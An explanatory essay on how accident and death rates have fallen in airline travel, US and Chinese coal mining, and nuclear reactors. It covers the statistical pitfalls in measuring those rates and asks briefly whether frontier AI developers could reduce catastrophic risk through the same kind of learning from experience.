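# How accident rates fell in aviation, nuclear power and mining, and whether AI development can learn the same way

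## What an accident rate is and what it means to learn from experience

An accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths in an activity divided by the amount of that activity. Airlines, nuclear regulators and mine inspectors have tracked these rates for decades, and most of the long-running ones have fallen. Someone who boards an airliner or starts a shift in a mine today is much less likely to be killed than someone who did so three generations ago, and serious reactor events have become rarer. One explanation is that these industries learned from experience, by correcting faults that accidents and near-accidents exposed. In other explanations, better machines, stricter rules or changes in what record-keepers counted matter more. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because some people expect its developers to make their systems safer by the same process, while others think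 the process needs conditions that AI lacks.

### Exposure, accidents, near misses and precursors

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors, gave the drivers no special instructions, and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months. Exposure was about 2 million miles, or almost 43,000 hours. The study counted as an accident any contact with an object that measurably transferred kinetic energy, including bumps that caused no damage, and found 82. The accident rate was therefore 41 per million miles, or about 1.9 per thousand hours. Only 15 of the 82 were reported to the police, so a researcher using only police files would have calculated a rate of 7.5 per million miles for the same drivers.

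A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In the driving study, these were near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits. Virginia Tech (2006), whose transportation institute ran the study, counted 761 near-crashes, about nine for every crash, and 8,295 milder conflicts. Near misses appeal to people who study rare accidents because they are so much more common. Researchers concluded in a later analysis for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, that near-crashes can usefully stand in for crashes when a study is too small to record many crashes.

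A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of the sequence of failures leading to a serious accident. For example, drivers looked away from the road just before almost 80% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes. These shares alone cannot show how dangerous a glance away is, because drivers also often look away without incident.

The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) connects precursors to near misses. In a near miss, one more event would have completed the sequence and caused an accident. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, the car ahead stops, and the driver looks up just in time to avoid a crash. The two precursors are the driver looking down and the car ahead stopping.

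Industries define "precursor" differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, reserves the term for events above a set severity. The same project's main report, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), explains that a threshold set too high leaves dangerous events that nobody anticipated unreported, while one set too low overwhelms analysts with false alarms. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible in new or immature technologies.

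### How the count and the denominator change the rate

Even in aviation, where the records are good, "accident" has no single meaning. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) quotes the US legal definition, which requires death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, sets the damage threshold at $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower, and has not adjusted it for inflation since 2005. As prices rise, less severe damage meets the threshold, so IATA's statistics understate how far the accident rate has fallen.

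IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven the year before. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reports four, down from ten. IATA counts cargo flights, charters and some repositioning flights, and with so few accidents, a small difference in which flights are counted is enough to turn a rise into a fall.

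The choice of denominator matters as much. The NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports*, from the US accident investigation board, list 18 airline accidents in 1992 and 31 in 2011. Between those two years the rate rose by about 13% per mile flown, 20% per flight hour and 50% per departure. The reason is that flights had become longer. The average went from about 94 minutes to 118, so each takeoff and landing came with more hours and more miles to dilute it. Haunschild and Sullivan use departures, because most airline accidents happen at takeoff or landing. (The comparison illustrates the arithmetic and is no guide to the trend: yearly counts this small jump about, and from March 1997 the airline category also took in scheduled aircraft with ten or more seats.)

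Travellers care about their own chance of dying, which none of those three measures gives. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra instead divide deaths by passenger boardings, and found one death per 13.7 million boardings for 2018 to 2022 (Fortune, 2025). A measure of this kind gives a crash on a full airliner more weight than a crash on a nearly empty one, so it can rise even when accidents become rarer. In 2025, according to ICAO, fatal accidents per million departures fell from 0.27 to 0.11, but deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. A single Air India crash that year killed 241 people on board, by IATA's count.

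Mining has a similar problem, because deaths can be counted per hour worked or per tonne dug. If new machinery doubles the coal each miner digs in an hour without changing the hourly risk of death, deaths per tonne halve even though no miner is safer. Deaths per tonne is useful for measuring how many lives are lost producing a country's coal, but it would be misleading as a measure of how dangerous the job is.

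### The experience curve

An experience curve is a falling relation between an accident rate and the total exposure accumulated so far. Its usual form is

rate = a × E^(−b)

where E is accumulated exposure, a is the rate when E equals one unit, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. The idea came from production costs, after Wright noticed in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper to build as the total number built went up. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the proportional fall for each doubling of E as 1 − 2^(−b), and this fall is the same wherever on the curve one starts.

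Take an imaginary airline industry with 10 accidents per million flights at the point where it has flown its first million, and let b be 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, each doubling of accumulated flights removes a fifth of the rate. At 2 million flights the rate is 8, at 4 million it is 6.4, and at 8 million about 5.1. To get down to 1 accident per million, the industry needs a little over ten doublings, or about 1.3 billion flights. Other values of b change the picture a good deal:

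| b | Fall in the rate per doubling of E | Doublings needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 3.3 |

If traffic is constant, an industry's cumulative experience doubles quickly at first and slowly later. Going from one year's worth of experience to two takes one year, but going from 50 to 100 takes fifty. If traffic grows exponentially, experience doubles at regular intervals, and its effect becomes hard to distinguish from that of the passage of time, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows for production costs.

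Engineers have found the same pattern in equipment failures. In 1964 J. T. Duane plotted the average running time per failure against total running time for products in reliability tests, with both axes logarithmic, and the points fell close to a straight line. NIST's *Duane plots*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, gives a rule of thumb that the slope, b, lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all such tests. A slope of 0.3 indicates a minimally effective effort, and 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve. In one of its worked examples, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours and the average time per failure rises from 33 hours to 187. There b is 0.437, which means the average failure rate falls by 26% each time total running time doubles. In these improvement programmes, a team looks for the causes of failure and removes them. Running the equipment longer gives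 the team more failures to study, but a team that logged every failure and changed nothing would have little reason to expect the same slope.

Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, assume that people learn from their mistakes as they gain experience, and fit accident data with an exponential curve that levels off at a minimum rate instead of falling forever. For British merchant and fishing vessels between 1994 and 2004, they measured experience in ship-years afloat and estimated the minimum at about 0.05 accidents per vessel per year, a level the fishing fleet had already reached. But the fishing fleet had roughly ten times as many vessels, so it accumulated ship-years about ten times faster, and anyone who fits one curve to both fleets attributes to experience the effects of any other differences between fishing boats and cargo ships.

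### Four routes to improvement

Nobody can tell from a falling accident rate alone why it fell. The most obvious possible reason is that an organisation learned from its own accidents. An airline executive described such a case to Haunschild and Sullivan. Within a year, the airline had two seemingly unrelated accidents. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. When the airline examined the two accidents together, it found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics rush.

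An organisation can also learn from near misses, before anyone is hurt. The National Academy of Engineering's committee regarded these as inexpensive lessons. The equipment usually survives and can be inspected, and witnesses may talk more freely than they would after a disaster with lawyers involved. But a near miss is ambiguous evidence. Something went wrong but no accident followed, so a manager who wants to believe the system is safe can also read it as a sign of safety.

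Organisations can also learn from other organisations' accidents, near misses and fixes, provided that the news reaches them and they act on it. Haunschild and Sullivan mention a case in which this did not happen. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

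The remaining route is better design or better rules that don't come from operating experience. If a laboratory develops a stronger brake, the next car is safer even though nobody has driven an extra mile. When research lowers costs in this way, economists who study energy technology call it "learning by research", as distinct from "learning by doing". *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that analysts who fit a curve with accumulated production as its only factor overestimate the effect of doing, because they credit it with the gains from research. Analysts who fit an accident curve with accumulated exposure as its only factor can make the same mistake. In practice the routes also overlap, because regulators write many rules in response to accidents, and those rules pass on experience.

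### Why the question is asked of AI

Long-run estimates of catastrophe from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depend heavily on whether the yearly risk stays constant. A fixed 1% chance each year accumulates to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100) and keeps rising towards certainty. If the chance starts at 1% but halves every decade, which is the pace MIT News reports for the risk of death per airline boarding since the late 1960s, the total levels off at about 14%. On an ordinary experience curve, with the same amount of activity every year and b at 0.5, the total is about 17% after a century and keeps climbing, because in the model set out in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* the expected number of failures grows without limit whenever b is below 1. A minimum rate of the kind Duffey and Saull propose would also lead to certainty in the end.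 The total therefore stays well short of certainty only if the yearly risk falls quickly and keeps falling. Whether AI developers could achieve that by trial and error depends partly on whether society would survive the errors, which is disputed.

Six conditions may have allowed the older industries to improve through experience. The record may show that some matter less than they seem to, or that an industry can make up for a missing one.

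- The operations are comparable and people can count them, so that a rate means much the same thing from one year to the next.
- Failures are survivable: however deadly, they leave the industry and society able to investigate and change course.
- Investigators can find the causes, which the National Academy of Engineering's committee thought often easier after a precursor than after an accident that had destroyed the evidence.
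- Organisations share their reports, even though fears about trade secrets, reputation and lawsuits give them reasons not to.
- Somebody has both the power and the incentive to impose the fixes, whether that is a regulator, an insurer or the company's own management.
- The technology changes slowly enough that a lesson from one generation of equipment is still valid for the next.

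## Deaths in air travel and coal mining since 1900

Most kinds of serious accident are now too rare for one year's count to be a reliable measure of risk. Deaths on airlines worldwide and in United States coal mines are useful to study because there have been enough of them, over enough decades, to show a trend. The coal record begins in 1900, and the best airline series begins in 1968.

### The risk of death per airline boarding

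Arnold Barnett has updated his figure for deaths per boarding several times, most recently with Jan Reig Torra. He counts deliberate attacks as well as accidents. His results, as MIT News lists them, improve in every period:

| Period | One death per | Deaths per 100 million boardings | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | 286 | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 133 | 2.1-fold |
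| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 77 | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 37 | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 13 | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 7 | 1.7-fold |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first period and the last, which is about 5.3 halvings. The midpoints of those periods are 47.5 years apart, so the risk halved about every nine years. Barnett's summary, a fall of about 7% a year, implies a halving every nine and a half years. The 1.7-fold fall in the last row is close to the long-run pace. It looks like a slowdown because the last period is only five years long, and its midpoint comes only seven and a half years after the previous one.

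Barnett's series measures the fall in risk, but he leaves open what caused it. When MIT News covered an earlier version, he said he would welcome research into the causes.

### The gap between countries

Death rates in air travel differ greatly between countries. For 2018–22, Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes India, Brazil and Turkey. In each of these groups, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings. In the third group, made up of all other countries, the risk was 36.5 times that of the first, or about one death per 2.2 million boardings.

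These figures imply that the third group had about a seventh of the world's boardings but roughly 85% of the deaths. Some of the gap comes from the method, since sorting countries by past deaths puts more deaths in the bottom group. But the gap was already wide in Barnett's earlier study, whose middle group was mostly countries that were industrialising fast and had recently become richer. For 2008–17, MIT News gives one death per 33.1 million boardings in the safest group and one per 1.2 million in the riskiest, a ratio of about 28.

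The riskiest group of countries has improved too, from one death per 400,000 boardings in 1998–2007 to one per 2.2 million now. The world as a whole had that rate around 2000. Barnett pointed out that these countries could in theory catch up faster, because other countries have already learned the lessons they need.

However, many accidents never lead to published lessons. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the required investigation reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa the figure was 19%, and African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–25, compared with 1.27 worldwide. But the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had the highest completion rate of any region, 81%, and the second-worst accident rate, so missing reports alone don't explain the differences between regions.

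The rates above also leave out deaths from Covid-19 transmission on aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that there were about 4,760 such deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. The published rates imply only about 1,000 deaths from accidents and attacks in 2018–22. Counting the two separately makes sense for measuring whether airlines have become better at avoiding crashes.

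### Whether 2025 and 2026 disturb the trend

Deaths vary so much from year to year that one bad year is weak evidence of a trend. By Barnett's count, 12 people died in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018. The aircraft maker Airbus uses a ten-year moving average for this reason, as it explains in *Traffic and Accidents in 2025*.

2025 was a bad year for airliner deaths. The *2025 Safety Report* (2026) from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group that keeps a worldwide accident database, lists 12 fatal airliner accidents, close to the 2020–24 average of 11.8. But 420 people aboard died, compared with an average of 173. Most of the difference comes from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 just after it took off from Ahmedabad on 12 June. Only one person on board survived, and 19 people died on the ground. A collision near Washington in January killed another 67 people, three of them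 in a military helicopter.

Other organisations' totals for the same year are very different. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists only 67 deaths on board because it leaves out the Air India crash. An international group that classifies accidents had labelled the cause "unknown or undetermined", and Boeing excludes crashes in that category until investigators settle on another cause. Boeing only recently added a 2016 EgyptAir crash, after the group reclassified it as a fire.

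| Organisation | What it covers | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners certified for more than 14 passengers | 12 | 420 on board |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of 5,700 kg or more, including cargo and charter flights | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 4 | 387, including people on the ground |
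| Boeing | Jets over 27,216 kg, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 3 | 67 on board |

The omission affects the death toll more than the accident rate. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–25, and adding one more would barely change its finding that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% from the decade before. But it would raise the number of deaths on board by more than a fifth, from 1,115 to 1,356.

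The rate of all accidents in Boeing's data fell by 35%, much less than the rate of fatal ones. Of the accidents recorded since 1959, 29% were fatal, compared with 10% of those in the last ten years. So deaths fell partly because a larger share of accidents now kill no one, unless record-keepers in the early decades missed many minor accidents.

It is fairer to compare 2025 with Barnett's trend. ICAO's rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers is one per 12.8 million, slightly worse than Barnett's average for 2018–22. If the risk had kept halving every nine years, the 2025 rate would have been about 50 per billion. The 2024 rate, 65 per billion, was also above the trend. In 2023, however, there was only one fatal accident, with 72 deaths on board, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

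IATA counts 710 deaths on board over the three years. If flights in 2023 carried as many passengers on average as in 2024, airlines carried about 14 billion passengers in total, so the risk of death was roughly one in 20 million. Barnett's trend predicts about one in 19 million. The estimate of one in 20 million is rough because it combines IATA's death count with ICAO's passenger numbers, but it gives no sign that the decline has stopped.

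IATA's own measure, "fatality risk", is less encouraging. IATA adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights, so a crash that kills everyone counts as one whether the aircraft held 19 people or 300. The five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–16 to 0.12 in 2015–19, and it was still 0.12 in 2021–25.

Turboprops, which are mostly small, explain much of the difference between the two measures. In 2021–25 their fatality risk was 0.77 per million flights, against 0.04 for jets. Because jets carry most passengers, turboprop crashes have little effect on Barnett's figure but a large effect on IATA's. IATA counts only about six fatal accidents a year worldwide, so the plateau could also be due to chance. Passengers as a whole have kept getting safer, but the evidence that the average flight has become safer since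 about 2019 is weak.

No airliner crash on the scale of Ahmedabad had occurred in 2026 by early December. Flight Safety Australia records that both pilots of an Air Canada flight died on 22 March when their aircraft hit a fire truck on the runway at New York's LaGuardia airport. A crash in Colombia in January killed 15 people on a small airliner, and one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September killed 17. The deadliest crash of the year, which killed 69 people, involved a Colombian military transport. Airline statistics do not normally include military flights.

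### Deaths per thousand US coal miners

The longer record is MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration that gives the number of miners and the number of deaths for each year. Dividing one by the other gives the rate:

| Year | Miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 448,581 | 1,489 | 3.32 |
| 1907 | 680,492 | 3,242 | 4.76 |
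| 1930 | 644,006 | 2,063 | 3.20 |
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 1.33 |
| 1968 | 134,467 | 311 | 2.31 |
| 1970 | 144,480 | 260 | 1.80 |
| 1972 | 162,207 | 156 | 0.96 |
| 1977 | 237,506 | 139 | 0.59 |
| 2000 | 108,098 | 38 | 0.35 |
| 2025 | 62,246 | 8 | 0.13 |

A miner who worked for thirty years at the 1900 death rate had nearly a one in ten chance of dying on the job, compared with about one in 220 at the average rate for 2021–25.

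Coal mining deaths were about 400 times lower in 2025 than in 1907, the worst year in the table. The death rate was 37 times lower, and the rest of the fall in deaths came from having only about one-eleventh as many miners. Over the whole 125 years, the rate halved about every 27 years, a third as fast as the risk of death on an airliner.

The decline was also far less steady than in aviation. The rate rose by 44% between 1900 and 1907, and in 1930 it was almost the same as in 1900. It fell by more than half over the next twenty years, then rose by 74% between 1950 and 1968.

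That last figure exaggerates the setback, because 1950 was an unusually safe year and an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968. Five-year averages are more reliable, and they show a rise of 15%, from 1.54 deaths per 1,000 miners in 1948–52 to 1.76 in 1964–68. Coal mining in the United States therefore went nearly two decades without becoming safer for individual miners. Total deaths fell by more than half because the workforce shrank by almost three-quarters.

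Then the rate fell by 47%, from 1.80 in 1970 to 0.96 in 1972. Part of this was luck, since an explosion that killed 38 miners in Kentucky at the end of 1970 had raised that year's rate, but the rate never returned to its old level. In 1972–76 it averaged 0.76, less than half the average for 1964–68. The fall followed a federal safety law passed at the end of 1969.

Accumulated experience is a poor explanation for such a sudden change. By the end of 1970, US coal miners had worked about 36.5 million miner-years since 1900, and the next two years added less than 1%. Even on the steepest experience curve in the earlier table, with b equal to 1, the rate would have fallen by less than 1%.

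Progress appears to have stalled again recently. The rate averaged 0.27 in 2006–10, 0.14 in 2011–15, 0.13 in 2016–20 and 0.15 in 2021–25. Between 1977 and 2025 the rate halved about every 22 years. If it had kept falling at that pace after 2011–15, about 34 miners would have died in 2021–25, but 49 did. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

### Rates per hour worked

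MSHA also publishes deaths per 200,000 hours worked. This is the time that 100 full-time employees work in a year, as the US Department of Labor explains in a 2026 release, *all-injury rate for mining industry reached historic low in 2025*. Multiplying the hourly rate by ten therefore gives deaths per 1,000 full-time workers. Recent figures for coal come from MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance*:

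| Fiscal year | Deaths | Deaths per 200,000 hours | Deaths per 1,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0.0051 | 0.05 |
| 2021 | 12 | 0.0225 | 0.23 |
| 2022 | 12 | 0.0201 | 0.20 |
| 2023 | 10 | 0.0155 | 0.16 |
| 2024 | 11 | 0.0174 | 0.17 |
| 2025 | 5 | 0.0085 | 0.09 |

The rate for 2025 is lower here than the 0.13 in the longer table, mainly because the US government's fiscal year ends in September. Five deaths fall within fiscal 2025, compared with eight in the calendar year. A difference in how workers are counted partly offsets this. The average coal miner works roughly 1,850 hours a year, not 2,000, so the rate per full-time worker is slightly higher than the rate per miner.

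Deaths per hour worked is a better measure than deaths per miner when working hours change. If a mine moved its staff from full-time to half-time work, its deaths per miner would halve even though each hour underground was as dangerous as before. But the hourly figures in MSHA's tables go back only to 1984, so rates for earlier years have to be calculated per miner.

### Defects in the coal figures

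From 1973 the longer table includes office workers, who face little of the danger, and this makes the rate look lower. If they were a tenth of the workforce in 1977, for instance, the rate for everyone else that year was 0.65, not 0.59. The change cannot explain the fall between 1970 and 1972, because it came afterwards.

Coal mining has also shifted toward surface mines, which produced roughly a quarter of US coal in 1950 and produce well over half today. Surface miners have no roof that can collapse on them and are less exposed to explosive gas. If the yearly death rate were 0.8 per 1,000 workers in underground mines and 0.3 in surface mines, reducing the share of miners working underground from 80% to 40% would lower the combined rate from 0.70 to 0.50, even though neither kind of mine had become safer. MSHA's long table does not separate the two, so it is not enough on its own to work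 out how much of the decline came from this shift.

A single disaster can distort the death rate for a whole year. The rate was 0.13 in 2009, 0.35 in 2010 and 0.14 in 2011. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 of the 48 miners who died in 2010, and without those deaths the rate would have been 0.14. An explosion at Monongah, also in West Virginia, killed more than 360 men in 1907 and raised that year's rate too. But even without those deaths the rate would have been about 4.2, well above the rate in 1900.

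This section counts deaths because injuries are much easier to hide, although injuries are hundreds of times more common and their rates are therefore less subject to chance. Between fiscal 1985 and 1988, according to MSHA, the injury rate in coal mines rose by 68%, from 6.58 to 11.05 per 200,000 hours, while the death rate fell by 38%. Injuries also jumped in metal and other non-coal mines. MSHA's tables include no explanation. The most likely one is that companies began to report injuries they had previously left out, since it is hard to see how mines of every kind could have become so much more harmful while fewer people died in them.

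If so, the long fall in injuries since then should also be read with some caution. The injury rate for US mining as a whole reached a record low of 1.74 in 2025, according to the Department of Labor. In coal mining, injuries have fallen by 74% since the late 1980s and deaths by 60%. Mines may have become better at preventing minor accidents than fatal ones, or they may again be reporting a smaller share of the minor ones.

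### How typical the US record is

Deaths have fallen much faster in China, the world's largest coal producer. According to official Chinese figures, deaths in coal mines fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 300 in 2020, although output more than doubled. Deaths per million tonnes fell from about 5 to about 0.06, halving roughly every three years. China's 2020 rate was similar to the US rate in the early 1990s.

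When miners dig more coal per hour, deaths per tonne fall faster than deaths per hour worked. In the United States, MSHA's figures show that deaths per ton fell by 80% between fiscal 1984–88 and fiscal 2021–25, while deaths per hour worked fell by 64%. China mechanised its mines and closed many small ones after 2002, so its rate per tonne probably overstates the improvement in safety by more than the American rate does. Chinese mine owners have also concealed deaths, some of which the authorities have exposed, but they would have had to hide a very large number to account for a fall as large as China's.

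A coal industry can therefore become safer faster than the average pace in the United States suggests. When deaths in China's coal mines began to fall, safer machinery and methods already existed elsewhere, but many of these had not yet been invented in 1900, so American miners had to wait for them.

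## Core damage in nuclear reactors and the analysis of precursors

Core damage, the overheating that destroys or melts the fuel inside a reactor, has happened only about a dozen times since the 1950s. That is too few cases to compare one decade with the next, as mine inspectors can do with deaths. Some researchers therefore fit statistical models to the few accidents there are, while others study precursors to core damage, which are much more common.

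### Counting the accidents

The usual measure of exposure is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) puts the world total at about 15,000 reactor-years and counts five cases of core damage at commercial power stations: one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10. The true rate could therefore be three times lower or higher, even if everybody agreed on the count.

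Counts of core damage accidents differ on whether Fukushima, where the same earthquake and tsunami disabled three reactors, was one accident or three. Counting it as one makes sense for estimating how often a site has a disaster, and counting it as three makes sense for estimating how often a reactor is lost. Counting one is also safer when calculating a confidence interval, because the standard formula assumes that accidents are independent.

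Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count Fukushima once but go back further. They use a list of ten accidents, which adds two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Chapelcross in Scotland and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at early American reactors. One of the American reactors was a research reactor in Idaho that did not supply the grid. Dividing each possible count by 15,000 gives these rates per 10,000 reactor-years:

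| Accidents included | Fukushima as one | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2.0 (3 accidents) | 3.3 (5) |
| The above and six at other power reactors | 6.0 (9) | 7.3 (11) |
| The above and the research reactor | 6.7 (10) | 8.0 (12) |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. All of them are now too high because they use an outdated total of 15,000 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque gave 14,500 in 2012, and roughly 400 reactors have run each year since, which would bring the total to about 20,000. No operator has reported core damage since Fukushima, so each rate in the table should fall by about a quarter.

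Such a rate is easy to misuse. In 2011 an engineer and an economist argued in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in the European Union within thirty years was a certainty. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, they divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by 143 reactors and thirty years, and got 1.22. But this is the expected number of accidents, not a probability, which cannot exceed one. At the same rate, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − e^(−1.22), or about 70%. Even that figure assumes that future European reactors will be as dangerous as the world's past reactors were on average, including the one at Chernobyl.

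### What a clean record can prove

A period without accidents also puts an upper limit on the likely accident rate. If accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. So after N reactor-years with no accident, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

The limit is often disappointingly high. The United States has had no core damage at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count 3,440 American reactor-years from 1980 onwards, which gives an upper limit of 8.7 per 10,000. That is higher than any rate in the table above, so American plants could have avoided core damage after 1980 even if they were no safer than the world average. The world's record since 2011 is only a little more informative, with about 6,000 reactor-years without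 core damage giving a limit of 5 per 10,000. That is lower than the estimates in the table that include the older accidents, but higher than both estimates based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone.

Regulators want rates much lower than this. International guidelines allow at most 1 per 10,000 reactor-years for older plants and 1 per 100,000 for new ones. To show by counting alone that its rate is below 1 per 10,000, an industry would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The United States has 95 reactors under regulatory oversight, according to the Nuclear Engineering International article *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so it would need more than 300 years. Showing that new plants meet their target would take ten times as long.

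Companies and regulators therefore rely on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a reactor could fail and combine the probabilities of the steps in each. An American industry institute calculated a rate of 0.2 per 10,000 reactor-years for US plants in 2008, far below the historical average for the world. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* that a fleet of 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years at a rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, but only every 2,500 years at a rate a hundred times lower.

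Accidents can disprove a low estimate of the core damage rate faster than accident-free years can confirm it. If the rate had always been 0.1 per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.15 core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The chance of none would have been 86%, and the chance of three or more separate accidents about one in 2,000. A rate that low can't have applied to all the world's reactors over their whole history, although it could be right for the best plants today.

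### Whether the rate has fallen

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested for a decline by fitting four models to the ten accidents on their list. In the simplest, the rate never changes. The next also has a constant rate, but starts from an earlier risk assessment, to which the model gives the same weight as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years of real experience. Another lets the rate fall by a fixed percentage each year. The last gives recent years more weight than distant ones. They ran each model with and without Fukushima:

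| Model | Estimate for 2010, per 10,000 reactor-years | Estimate for 2011, after Fukushima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Constant rate, starting from a risk assessment | 4.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Fixed yearly fall | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| More weight on recent years | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 |

In the third model, the rate falls by 11% a year, halving every six years, and the trend is far too strong to be chance. But half of the accidents on the list had happened by 1969, when there were few reactors, and several of these were in sodium-cooled or gas-cooled designs that the industry later largely abandoned. The fall could therefore be due as much to a change of technology as to experience with running reactors.

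The model also doesn't allow the core-melt rate to level off. By 2010 its estimate implied one core melt about every 240 years across 433 reactors, and Fukushima happened the next year. That could have been bad luck, but we would also expect it if the decline had slowed while the model kept extrapolating the earlier trend.

The fourth model has the opposite problem, because it discounts past experience too quickly. Each year counts for only 0.814 times as much as the year after it, so an accident ten years ago has about 13% of the weight of one today. With 433 reactors, the estimate in effect rests on about 2,300 reactor-years. One new accident should then add about 1/2,300 to the estimated rate, or 4 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is roughly ten times the 2010 estimate. The paper's abstract also gives a tenfold increase, so the 44-fold increase in its results is hard to explain. On either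 figure, a single accident cancels decades of apparent progress. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find this realistic, because Fukushima exposed underestimated natural hazards and weak regulators that could exist elsewhere.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) used a much broader definition of an accident so that they would have more cases to study. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in property damage, at power plants or elsewhere in the nuclear industry, including mines and fuel factories. To measure the trend, they divided the number of events that cost at least $20 million by the number of reactors in operation.

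They found that the rate fell steeply from 1970 until around the time of Chernobyl and then stayed roughly flat, at 20 to 30 events per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. Two curves, one for the years before Chernobyl and one for after, fit the data better than a single curve. The slight fall after Chernobyl was not statistically significant.

For the decades after Chernobyl, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a decline that continued until 2010, while Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette find that progress had mostly stopped. The results differ partly because the two studies count different things, since most events that cost $20 million involve no core damage. But the 2015 study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette is more able to detect a plateau, because it uses 103 events instead of ten and tests whether the trend changed. The other study's model assumes a fixed yearly fall.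 Both studies support an improvement between the 1960s and the 1980s, but neither gives good evidence that core damage became rarer after that.

Fewer accidents also need not mean less harm. The median cost of the $20 million events fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest became much larger. After 1980, the probability that such an event costs more than x million dollars is approximately

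(x / 20)^(−0.55)

Events ten times as expensive are only about 3.5 times as rare. With an exponent this small, one accident can outweigh all the others, and Fukushima accounts for almost 60% of the total damage in the database. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggest that the safety measures introduced after Three Mile Island made moderate accidents less common but did not prevent extreme ones. They also suspect that companies began reporting more small events, which would lower the median damage without improving safety.

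Forecasts of the next disaster are very uncertain for the same reason. The 2015 study gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) gives a range of 60 to 150 years for a fleet of the same size.

Some of the learning is visible without statistics. An accident at EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, led to a rule that reactors must be designed so that a rise in power tends to slow the chain reaction. A fire at Windscale in England in 1957 helped establish the principle that reactors should have several barriers against radioactive releases. After the accident at Three Mile Island, plants built full-scale control-room simulators. Some nuclear experts consider accident statistics meaningless because such changes mean that the next reactor to have an accident will differ from the last one that did. Wheatley,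 Sovacool and Sornette reply that insurers have other clients who also learn from their losses, and still find stable patterns.
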